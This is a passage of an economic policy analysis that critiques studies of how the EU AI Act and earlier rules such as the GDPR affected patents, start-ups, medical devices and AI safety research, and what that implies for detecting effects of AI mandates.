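Tomić and Dragičević tested whether patents follow the date of a law or the build-up of policy before it. They measured how strongly the EU had signalled its intentions by a running total of 17 named EU policy documents on AI, such as strategies and white papers. They then regressed the logarithm of EU patents on this total and a variable that switches on with the AI Act.

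| Field | Coefficient on policy documents | Coefficient on the law |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.467 (t = 8.55) | −0.769 (t = 1.38) |
| Privacy | 0.103 (t = 4.95) | 0.014 (t = 0.13) |
| Green technology | −0.008 (t = 0.59) | 0.202 (t = 3.46) |

For AI and privacy, the running total predicts patents, and the law's date adds almost no predictive power. For green technology, the reverse is true. Tomić and Dragičević interpret the AI result as a sign that companies were responding to the EU's growing commitment well before the Act.

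The coefficient for AI is too large for that to be the whole explanation. It implies that each additional policy document is associated with about 60 percent more AI patents, after allowing for a steady trend. One white paper is unlikely to have such a large effect. Documents and patents both multiplied as AI advanced, and governments probably wrote more about AI because companies were inventing more of it. The regression has at most 19 yearly observations for one economy, so it can't separate these explanations. The researchers also tested a false date three years before the proposal and again found signs of an early response, but an existing trend would produce the same result.

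Public spending is a further complication. Tomić and Dragičević found that EU industrial policy and the AI Act moved together so closely, with a correlation above 0.95, that they couldn't separate the two. They therefore describe their result as the combined effect of regulation and funding. But the €43 billion Chips Act, part of the funding they mention, can't explain the patent results, because the EU adopted it in 2023, two years after their patent comparison ends.

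**The start-up results** point in the opposite direction. Among more than 55,000 AI start-ups listed in the company database Crunchbase, the number founded in the EU fell relative to the United States after April 2021. The GDPR had only a slight, temporary effect when measured the same way. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the later period. If it inspired more new companies in America, where investors and AI researchers were concentrated, the gap would have widened even without the Act. Crunchbase may also be slower to list new European companies than American ones, which would make the most recent years look worse for Europe.

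Even a correct estimate for start-ups would not show what happened to safety research, because new companies do very little of it and aren't subject to the heavier duties on general-purpose models. The finding matters more for the choice of comparison group, since fewer new companies would mean fewer European developers outside those duties to study.

**The medical-device results** cover approvals, patent filings and venture capital. Graham and Nur Akcan found no sustained significant change after the announcement, except for a difference between the average values for EU and non-EU countries in data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The date is a problem here too, because the EU's new Medical Device Regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and changed how every such device reaches the market. Yearly or even quarterly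 data can't separate the effects of the two events.

Patents are an especially poor measure of safety research. Developers publish most of their safety research as papers or reports, and the patent category for neural networks doesn't distinguish methods that make models safer from methods that make them more capable. Patent offices also normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so most of those filed in January 2026, when California's law took effect, will become public in mid-2027.

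### What the precedents imply for AI mandates

Privacy law made using data more expensive and emissions trading made emitting carbon more expensive, and companies looked for ways to do less of each. Under a compute threshold, the equivalent of data-saving AI would be methods that train a good model with less computation. Research on those methods might respond to the EU's threshold more than safety research does, and a study could count both. The duty to evaluate models instead requires an activity directly, so the response may depend more on how thoroughly regulators check the work.

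The timing of the GDPR's effects also varied widely. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, European websites' use of web technology fell by about 15 percent just after the law began to apply, then largely recovered by the end of 2018. Surveys of German companies show a slower response. In 2019, 14 percent said the law had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped them from starting, but in every survey since 2020 the figure has been at least 56 percent. These surveys have no comparison group, and companies may exaggerate the harm from a law they dislike. Still, six months of data under California's law could easily reflect a temporary reaction or miss a slow one.

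Large companies seem to cope better with regulation. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22 percent on average, but by less for larger firms. Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Frontier-model laws apply to some of the world's largest companies, so the cost of compliance alone is unlikely to change their research much.

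If AI mandates have effects as small as those of earlier rules, current studies are unlikely to detect them. In the invented example, each bound developer would have published 25 safety papers without the rule, so a 10 percent increase, the upper end of the estimate for emissions trading, would add 2.5 papers. With 4 bound and 8 unbound developers, a study would detect that effect about one time in ten. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take around 90 developers in each group.
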